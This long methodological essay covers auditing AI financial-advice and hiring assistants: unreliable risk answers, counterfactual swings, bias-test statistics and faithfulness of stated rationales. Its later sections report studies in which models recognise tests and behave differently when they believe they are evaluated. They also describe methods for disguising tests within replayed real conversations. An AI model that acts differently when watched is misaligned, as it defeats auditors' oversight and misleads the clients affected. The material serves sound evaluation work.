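For *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues used two surveys that had asked the same people the same question twice. In the American Survey of Consumer Finances, one person in each of 3,712 households chose one of four statements in 2007 and again in 2009. The statements ranged from being unwilling to take any financial risk to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. In 41% of households, the person chose a different statement the second time, and in 7.5% the answer moved by two or more levels. The correlation between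 first and second answers (the retest correlation) was 0.47.

In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more.

Vague wording may be partly to blame, since people have to decide for themselves what "substantial" and "average" risks are. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) make this criticism of the American question in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*. They studied a question with concrete stakes, which asked whether people would swap a secure job for one with an even chance of doubling their income for life or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions varied the size of the cut. Answers to this question were even less steady. Among 693 people who answered in both 1992 and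 1994, almost half changed category, and the correlation was 0.27.

Some clients have good reason to change their answers. The two American interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Bricker, Bucks and colleagues, in *Changes in Family Finances from 2007 to 2009*, show that the share of families unwilling to take any risk rose by 11.8 percentage points among those that fell more than ten percentiles in the wealth distribution, compared with 5 to 6 points among those whose position changed less. An adviser should follow a change like that. But Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, estimates from 12,000 respondents that lasting differences between people account for 73% of the systematic variation in risk tolerance, so real changes of mind probably explain only part of the switching.

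### What the second answer does to the advice

Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets from the American survey. Each profile gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one answer. One version contained the 2007 answer and the other the 2009 answer. Where the answers differed, the two prompts formed a counterfactual pair in which the client, rather than the auditor, had changed the answer.

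Seven models each recommended a percentage to hold in stocks. The swing is the average absolute difference between the two recommendations for the same household. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent every prompt twice to measure how much the recommendations varied when the prompt stayed the same.

| Percentage points of stocks | Swing, all households | Swing where the answer changed | Same prompt repeated |
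| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The recommendation moved by at least 20 points for 23 to 35% of households, depending on the model. The advice moved by about as much (11.2 to 17.7 points) with the Basel–Berlin ratings, which people gave six months apart with no crisis in between, so the financial crisis can't explain the movement.

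The researchers also rewrote the prompt in three ways for 100 households. They told the model that it had a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, put the profile in the client's own voice, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. No rewording changed any model's swing by more than 2.5 points, so the swing doesn't depend much on how the auditor writes the prompt. The recommendations themselves may still have changed, since a new wording could lower both of a client's recommendations by 10 points and leave the swing the same.

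To see the whole response curve, they described each of another 100 households at every rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the curve flattened near the top. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

### Larger swings for younger clients

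For clients under 40, the swing averaged 20.4 points across the seven models, compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often (53% of them did, against 34% of the older group). Each point on the scale also moved their advice more, by 8.4 percentage points on the response curves, against 5.2 for the older group. The models limit how much older clients should hold in stocks, so their advice has less room to move. At a rating of 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for the younger group and 55% for the older one.

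A higher ceiling for younger clients is reasonable, but it makes a mistaken answer more harmful to them. Some of their changed answers may also reflect real changes in their attitude to risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* that people's self-reported attitudes to risk are most stable in middle age.

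The least wealthy third of households had larger swings than the wealthiest third (17.1 points against 11.2), but they were also younger. Once Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for age, income and education, they could no longer distinguish the effect of wealth from zero.

### How much the advice should move

If the answer contains both information and error, the advice should move, but less than if the answer were exact. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed to deal with errors in test scores, gives a formula for how much less.

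The client's answer is x = t + e, where t is her true willingness to take risk and e is the error. The retest correlation r estimates the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people. The answer predicted from her other facts, such as age and income, is m, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that these predictions account for.

Set the variance of x to 1, so that t has a variance of r and m has a variance of R². The part of her true willingness that the facts don't predict, t − m, then has a variance of r − R². The part of her answer that they don't predict, x − m, has a variance of 1 − R², because it also includes the error. When her answer differs from the prediction, the share of the difference to believe is therefore

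(r − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

and the best estimate of her true willingness is m + 0.33 × (x − m). Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), her facts predict a 2, and she picks 3. The estimate is 2.33. If the assistant would add 24 points of stocks for a client who was certainly one level bolder, it should add only 8 for her.

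The share is lower than the retest correlation because the facts already contain some of the reliable information in the answer, and the rest of the answer is noisier. The Basel–Berlin profiles contained almost no other useful facts, so R² was close to zero and the share was r, or 0.57.

Kimball and colleagues had earlier made a similar correction to the answers about jobs, and it affected extreme answers most. Taken at face value, accepting the riskiest job implied a risk tolerance of at least 3.27 on their scale. After allowing for error, they estimated this tolerance at 0.387, still nearly twice the population average of 0.206.

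To apply the formula to a model, an auditor needs to know how strongly the model would respond to a completely reliable answer. Bakshi and colleagues approximated this by adding a note that answers to the question were very reliable. Five models responded almost exactly as strongly without the note as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly without it and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly, but the formula justifies only 33%.

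Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice swung 2.4 times as far as the formula allows, and the other models' advice swung 3.0 to 3.3 times as far. These multiples follow almost automatically from the 0.33, since a model that makes no allowance for error will move about 1/0.33, or three, times as far as one that makes the full allowance. The experiment adds evidence that most of the models make no allowance.

### Where the reliability discount could be wrong

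The calculation depends on five assumptions:

1. The answer is the client's true willingness plus an error that is unrelated to it.
2. The error is also unrelated to her other facts.
3. The recommended stock share rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
4. The retest correlation measures reliability, so every change of answer is an error.
5. The model's response to an answer it is told is very reliable shows how it would treat a perfectly known attitude.

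The straight line is an approximation, because the four statements aren't evenly spaced and the response curve flattens at the top. When Bakshi and colleagues treated the statements as bands on a continuous scale, the share to believe rose to 0.40 and the multiples fell to between 2.0 and 2.7.

The fifth assumption could be wrong in two ways. A model might ignore the note and keep allowing for error, which would make the multiples too high. Or it might treat the note as an instruction to give the answer more weight than it otherwise would, which would make them too low.

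The fourth assumption is the most doubtful, because some people really did change their minds during the crisis. If so, the answers are more reliable than 0.47 suggests, and the models' swings are less excessive:

| Assumed reliability | Share to believe | Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing, as a multiple of the formula's | The other six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.44 | 3.04 to 3.29 |
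| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.77 | 2.20 to 2.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 2.03 to 2.20 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.69 to 1.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.35 to 1.46 |

At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing is statistically compatible with the formula, but 0.80 is probably too high for a single question. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled long-running surveys of 579,114 people and used a model that separates random error from real change. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70) for questions about people's own attitude to risk. Those questions covered health, work and leisure as well as money, so the figure may not be exactly right for the question used here. Still, it suggests that six of the seven models move about twice as far as the answer justifies, rather than three times.

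None of this affects the measured swings of 10 to 16 points, which don't depend on the formula. The formula also doesn't show which portfolio is right.

### Warning the model that the answer is noisy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that the answers were not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

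A model that gave every client the same advice would also show a small swing, so the researchers divided the swing by the standard deviation of the advice across clients. With the warning, this ratio fell clearly for four models because they gave less weight to the answer and more to the client's age. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

By these measures, the warning appeared to improve Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice, cutting its swing from 11.2 points to 5.2, close to the formula's 4.6. But across the seven models, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for clients at the two boldest levels. The models had moved everyone towards a standard middle portfolio instead of the one predicted from each client's own facts. An auditor who tests a remedy should therefore check the average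 recommendation for each answer as well as the swing.

### Asking more questions

Participants in the Basel–Berlin study also reported how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Adding those three answers to the profile reduced the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models, but the differences between clients' portfolios shrank by about the same proportion. Adding the answers also lowered the average stock allocation by 5.8 to 12.1 points. The questions were about particular products, so this isn't a fair test of asking about the same attitude several times.

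In theory, repeated measurement should help. If three equally good questions each have a reliability of 0.47, their average has a reliability of

3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73

The client's other facts would also predict this steadier average better, raising R² from 0.21 to about 0.32. The share to believe would then rise from 0.33 to about 0.6, so the assistant could properly respond almost twice as strongly to what the client says. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions are considerably more reliable than single questions, but nobody tried such a measure on the models in these experiments. A bank could average returning clients' past answers to the same question.

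### Asking the client which answer is right

The warning and the extra questions apply to every client, so they can't distinguish a mistaken answer from a real change of mind. A human adviser who noticed the difference could just ask. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the American households, fixing the analysis before they collected any answers. They gave the model each client's previous answer and today's, in three scenarios:

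- The answers match, and the client confirms that nothing has changed.
- Today's answer is one level away, and the client explains that she misunderstood the statements and that her previous answer still holds.
- Today's answer is one level away, and the client says that she has deliberately changed her mind.

The unwanted swing is the difference between the advice given to a client who corrects a mistake and the advice given to one whose answer never changed. It should be close to zero. The advice should still shift when the client confirms a change.

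| Averages for seven models, in percentage points | Unwanted swing | Response to a confirmed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Add the warning, then advise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Ask the question, then advise | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| Put the question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The figure in the first row is much higher than the swings of 10 to 16 points because every household in this test changed its answer. The warning halved the unwanted swing, but it also halved the response to clients who really had changed their minds. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted swing and kept all of the proper response. The remaining swing was no larger than repeat-prompt noise, which ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 points in this test. Asking the question also led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to recommend 2.8 points less in stocks to clients whose answers hadn't changed.

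This was an easy test for the models because the scripted client restated the correct answer in full, and a model only had to follow her latest words. When questioned, she could say whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty, but none of the scenarios included an uncertain client. A real client may well be unsure and ask the model what it thinks.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 64 people played investors in conversations with an AI adviser. The AI often matched human advisers at finding out what participants wanted, but it could struggle when their needs conflicted. When it misunderstood their preferences, it had little effect on their choices or even steered them towards unsuitable investments. The participants worked from written descriptions of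 an investor, so they had settled preferences to convey, which a real client may not have.

The researchers also supplied the question, which an assistant might not ask unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, over half of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified more than half of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones, and giving them relevant documents made them less likely to ask. Newer models may do better, particularly with financial advice. A bank can avoid relying on the model by having its software compare each new answer with the stored one and trigger the question whenever they differ.

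A new client has no stored answer to compare against, so the software could ask her the risk question in two forms and follow up if her replies disagree.

### When a correction overrides the client

Moving a client from 4% to 22% in stocks corrects a mistake if she ticked the wrong box, but overrides her decision if she meant her answer. A single answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

The reliability discount can have the same effect as the warning. Suppose the assistant recommends 4% in stocks at level 1 and 28% at level 2. The 52-year-old refuses all risk, which is level 1, but her facts predict level 2. The formula gives an estimated willingness of 2 + 0.33 × (1 − 2) = 1.67, which corresponds to about 20% in stocks. That estimate minimises the average error across many clients like her, but she may be a client who would give the same answer every time.

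The case for overriding a client is stronger when her willingness to take risk exceeds her capacity for it, in Ross and Lo's terms, because the bank can recommend fewer stocks without claiming to know her preferences better than she does. A large capacity for risk doesn't justify the reverse, because a client who could afford to lose money may still prefer not to. But if she is left in cash because of a misread question, she may give up decades of returns, so the bank has reason to explain that cost and ask her again rather than silently change her portfolio.

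A discount also makes advice depend on what similar people tend to say. If the bank used gender to predict the answer, a man and a woman who gave identical answers could receive different portfolios, even though the bank had classified gender as irrelevant. Bakshi and colleagues recommend that a bank that discounts answers calculate the adjusted score in its own software, where staff can check it, rather than through an instruction in the prompt. They also think the bank should be able to explain the adjustment to the client.

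The bank will also need to revise its specification, which requires the stock allocation to fall by at least 10 points when risk tolerance changes from moderate to conservative. An assistant that correctly lowered the allocation by 8 points instead of 24, because the client's answer was unreliable, would fail that test. The bank could apply the 10-point minimum only to answers that the client has confirmed. If a change was unconfirmed, the assistant would be expected to ask the client about it before making a new recommendation.

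## When the test itself produces the verdict

An auditor can follow every step so far and still reach the wrong verdict because of how she built the test. Suppose she puts two client files into one prompt, identical except for the names Karen and Kevin, and asks for a portfolio for each. The assistant recommends 60% in stocks for both and passes. But any capable model can detect that only the names differ, and no real client's request looks like this. The assistant might still treat Karen and Kevin differently when they write in on different days.

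The auditor can also fail an assistant that has done nothing wrong. If her schedule happens to assign the name Karen mostly to files with short investment horizons, the assistant will correctly recommend fewer stocks to clients with that name, and she may wrongly attribute the difference to the name.

### One question, three formats

Published audits of racial bias in language models disagree, sometimes about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) traced some of the disagreement to the question format. The benchmark gave 14 models invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white ones.

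In a third format, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical apart from the names, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the racial comparison less obvious, the median model did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between white claimants and another group rose from $36 to $121.

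Some of the $121 is probably due to chance rather than bias. The figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance alone would make it positive, and chance produces much larger gaps when the appeals differ. An auditor can estimate the part due to chance with a placebo test that uses the same mix of appeals but takes all the names from one group and divides them into arbitrary subgroups.

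Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such a placebo when they checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 fictional profiles in each field, put 40 names on each one, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four candidates.

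Before collecting any answers, Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they would compare three racial groups with white applicants, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The reversal didn't appear in hiring either, where the gap between Black and white applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking. However, the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, so the test could not rule out a reversal as large as the published one. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed tied ranks, and they think the strict order forced by earlier audits may have produced part of the original effect.

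### Ranking identical candidates

The ranking prompts came in four kinds. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request had been for, once as an open question and once with a list of five possible answers.

| Four candidates in one prompt | Ranked all equal | Volunteered that it was a fairness test | Picked "fairness test" from the list |
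| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same application, four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, four racial groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, one racial group (placebo) | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models also tied every candidate who differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. An auditor who had only the first row would not see this and might conclude that the models had recognised a bias test and hidden their preferences. A tie was the obvious answer because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed equal ranks. These near-identical applications were also the ones that looked like tests, so the experiment can't show whether recognising a test contributed to the ties. Either way, the ties don't show what the models do when candidates differ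 in more than these details.

The last column is misleading in another way. The placebo prompts contained no racial comparison at all, yet the models called 74% of them fairness tests when the list offered that answer. An auditor who wants to know whether her prompts look like tests should therefore ask an open question, and ask it about some placebo prompts too. (A keyword rule sorted the open answers here, and nobody checked it independently, so the 89% and 2% are approximate.)

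A bank that wants to compare Karen with Kevin should send their files in separate sessions. If the real product ranks people, for instance by choosing which loan application staff read first, the auditor needs a disguised comparison. She puts four different applications in each prompt and rotates the names across prompts, so that every name appears equally often on every application and in every position. She then averages the results for each name, because the averages can reveal a bias that no single prompt would.

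### How large a problem could the audit have missed?

A planted control, like the test copy told to favour some of the Kevins, can show how small a bias the audit would catch. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings, then tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
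| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the audit could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The published ranking gap was 0.067, so these controls show that the method works for disparities much larger than the one in dispute. A bank should plant a bias of the size it would be unwilling to accept.

The auditor can also calculate the smallest effect that her audit would probably detect. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, it is

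smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The standard error for Black applicants in the hiring rankings was 0.090 places, so the smallest detectable effect was about 0.25, nearly four times the published gap of 0.067. If the true gap had been 0.067, an audit of this size would have detected it only about 12% of the time and otherwise reported "no significant difference." Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 sets of candidates to the original 150 and fitted a simpler statistical model to all of them. This cut the standard error to 0.027 and the smallest detectable effect to 0.074.

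Even then, a non-significant result doesn't show that a gap is small. An equivalence test can, by comparing the confidence interval with a limit set in advance, called the margin, much as in the earlier name-change audit. At the 5% level, the system passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. For the enlarged hiring sample, with an estimate of 0.008, the interval is

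0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The margin was 0.067, so the system passes the equivalence test. With the original 150 sets, the interval would have reached 0.17 and the system would have failed, even though the ordinary test found no significant difference in either sample.

A difference can also be distinguishable from zero and still lie within the margin. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092 before correction for multiple tests. The equivalence test showed that the advantage was smaller than the published 0.09.

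These passes have limits. The researchers disclose that they ordered the extra rankings after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest detectable ranking effects were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so a penalty of the published size could still exist there. The researchers also based their margins on Lukk's estimates, not on a judgment about how much harm an applicant should have to bear. A bank has to make that judgment itself, for example by deciding that the average stock allocation for Karen and Kevin may differ by at most two percentage points.

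### No flips in 300 cases

Sometimes an audit finds no failures at all. Suppose the auditor rewords the files of 300 different clients and no recommendation changes. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, which would be 500 clients a year at a bank that makes 50,000 recommendations. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same calculation for a much larger sample. In 100,000 conversations, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

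The 300 cases must be independent. Ten rewordings for each of 30 clients also make 300 prompts, but one client's recommendations may all stay the same for a single reason, such as the client's facts being far from the boundary between two portfolios. In the worst case, the auditor has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

### Three sources of false alarms

Running many tests is the most familiar way for an audit to produce a false finding. If there were no real differences, 36 tests at the 5% level would still produce 1.8 significant results on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. A bank that repeats its name test for every combination of five age groups, four products and two languages runs 40 tests.

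Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/36, the second with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. She finds the last p-value below its threshold and counts it and all those before it as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%.

In the lending ratings, for example, Black applicants scored 0.045 points higher than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would look convincing if this were the only comparison reported. But the correction's first threshold is 0.0014, and the result was not significant after correction. The correction may have hidden a real effect, and the researchers concede that their ratings are compatible with a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants. An auditor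 can reduce this risk by naming a few main tests in advance and checking any surprising result from the rest on fresh cases.

The order of a list can also cause a false alarm. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference was too uncertain to show that position mattered more. An auditor who always lists Kevin first could mistake his advantage for sex discrimination. Rotating the names prevents this mistake, but the position effect is still a fault if the deployed assistant ranks applicants, because an applicant's place on the list is not a relevant fact.

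The remaining source is uneven assignment of cases, which misled Vohra and Ravikiran themselves. They repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions, and under one rewording Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants. The original instructions had produced almost no gap, so the change of wording appeared to have caused racial bias.

The cause was the schedule that assigned names to applications. If an auditor assigns four names in rotation to 12 files and then goes through the files again, the first name always lands on files 1, 5 and 9, because 12 is a multiple of four. Something similar had happened here. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with white names averaged 3.39, so the Black names had gone to weaker applications. That 0.43-point gap, about 0.32 standard deviations, accounts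 for the entire effect. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to −0.01, and when they reassigned the names with equal quotas, it was +0.01.

The problem arose only in a smaller follow-up, because the main experiment had put every name on every application. The bank's auditor should check every subset she analyses, including those left after she drops unusable answers. Before comparing recommendations, she can compare the average age, savings and horizon of the files under each name, along with what the assistant recommended for those files before she added the names.

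### How models tell tests from real use

Test prompts tend to be complete, neatly laid out and free of irrelevant detail, unlike clients' messages. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would score the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

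On the same transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the user's motivation, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. A model that misses a test when asked one question may therefore recognise it when asked another.

Much of the clue that a model is being tested is formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of open models, reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same measure fell from 64% to 49%, no better than guessing, once the comparison controlled for format. The best open model scored 62%. This is encouraging for auditors because format is easy to change.

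Realistic prompts can also reveal problems that tidy ones miss, even when the model doesn't recognize the tidy prompts as a test. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found hiring gaps of up to 12 percentage points once they added realistic context to their prompts.

### Does recognising a test change the answer?

Telling a model that it is being tested can change the behaviour an audit is meant to measure. In one experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models skewed their estimates towards that side. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was an evaluation of the models' behaviour, the bias shrank for almost all of those tested. It nearly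 disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A biased assistant could pass a bank's audit in the same way. But the added sentence was blunter than anything an auditor would write, and it may have worked partly as an instruction to be careful. A model that only detects signs of a test might react less. Betley and colleagues also found that adding the standard system prompt from Anthropic's chat product cut the bias by more than half in two Claude models, so an audit without the bank's own system prompt can mislead even if the model detects no signs of a test.

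Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. None of these results concerns portfolios, so a bank can't assume that a model's recognition of a test is harmless or that it explains a pass.

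If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The models' activations distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Frequent mentions are still a warning sign, and Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

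Reasoning settings may matter too. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the reasoning versions of three models detected tests 9 to 31 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions. Vohra and Ravikiran saw no such rise when they turned reasoning on for two models, but the racial gap in those models' hiring ratings nearly vanished. As with temperature, the auditor should use the setting that clients get.

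### Hiding tests in ordinary traffic

Tests are hardest to recognize when they are built from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. When GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts, it flagged as tests 98.9 to 100% of those from standard evaluations and 5.38% of those from real use. The rate for the replayed conversations was close to that for real use.

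A bank can adapt this method to counterfactual pairs:

1. Draw a random sample of past client conversations that the bank has permission to use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after a client's message, keeping the system prompt, documents and tools that the assistant had at that point.
3. Change one fact or one piece of wording in the client's message, and leave the typing errors and digressions alone.
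4. Send the original and the edited version in separate sessions, mixed in with other requests, and block any real trades.
5. In fresh sessions, ask an open question about the purpose of some edited and some untouched conversations. If the model calls the edited ones tests more often, the edits are showing.

Step 3 is harder in a long conversation. If the auditor changes "12 years" to "2 years" in the client's latest message, an earlier reply may still mention her 12-year horizon. Rewriting that reply is risky, because *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can detect inserted or edited replies better than chance. The auditor can more safely change the client's first mention of her horizon and have the assistant write all its replies again.

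Replayed conversations also predicted real behaviour better than a standard set of difficult prompts. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time with replayed conversations and 54% of the time with the difficult prompts. But they underestimated one fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the test environment didn't match the live one. A bank whose test copy uses last month's fund database could underestimate a fault in a similar way.

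Live tools are hard to copy safely, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original tool responses, a matching copy of the code, examples from other sessions and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

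An outside auditor may have no access to client conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. The predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and multi-step tasks. Few of those conversations will resemble a request for a portfolio, so an auditor could use them to learn how people phrase things but would need another source for the clients' circumstances.

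## Whether the model's stated reasons can serve as evidence

Many institutions keep the model's written rationale as their record of why a client got a recommendation. For the 52-year-old, it might read, "A balanced portfolio suits your moderate risk tolerance, your 12-year horizon and your savings of $240,000." All three facts are correct, and a human adviser could have written the same sentence. But the model generates the rationale by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, so the rationale may be plausible without describing what drove the recommendation.

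A rationale written after the recommendation can't have influenced it, though it may still be accurate. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" can affect the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

### Testing one client's reasons

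When a model names the facts behind a recommendation, an auditor can check each one by experiment. A fact is necessary if changing it would change the recommendation. It is sufficient if the recommendation would stay the same with that fact kept and the others hidden. If the auditor sends each edited prompt n times, the scores are

necessity = (answers that differ from the original when only this fact changes) / n

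sufficiency = (answers that match the original when only this fact is kept) / n

The auditor also needs to score the facts the model didn't cite, because otherwise she can't detect omissions. Here are invented results for the 52-year-old, with ten repeats of each prompt. To measure sufficiency, she replaced the other facts with "unknown".

| Fact | Cited | Change | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
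| Risk tolerance | First | Moderate to conservative | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Time horizon | Second | 12 years to 2 years | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Savings | Third | $240,000 to $24,000 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Age | No | 52 to 72 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Income | No | $85,000 to $30,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Debt | No | $30,000 to $150,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both scores need a baseline. Suppose the assistant departs from "balanced" in one of ten repeats of the original prompt, and recommends "balanced" in five of ten when every fact is hidden. The assistant cited the horizon and the savings, but the horizon scores no better than the baselines. The savings score better than only the sufficiency baseline, by one answer in ten, which could easily be chance. Age, which the assistant didn't cite, changes the portfolio eight times out of ten. The bank's specification requires a large response to the horizon and only a small one to age, so the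 assistant responds too little to the horizon and too much to age. A compliance officer who read the rationale would miss both faults.

A fact can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a client is conservative and needs her money in two years, either fact alone might lead to a cautious portfolio. Changing one leaves the other in place, so both have a necessity score near zero even though the assistant uses both. The auditor can detect this by changing both facts at once.

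Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two standard measures, one based on deleting the cited text and the other on keeping only that text, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between such measures should depend on the explanation's purpose. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must reflect its actual basis. An applicant who wants to know what to fix before reapplying probably cares more about whether the cited reasons were necessary for the rejection.

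### Do models name the facts that matter?

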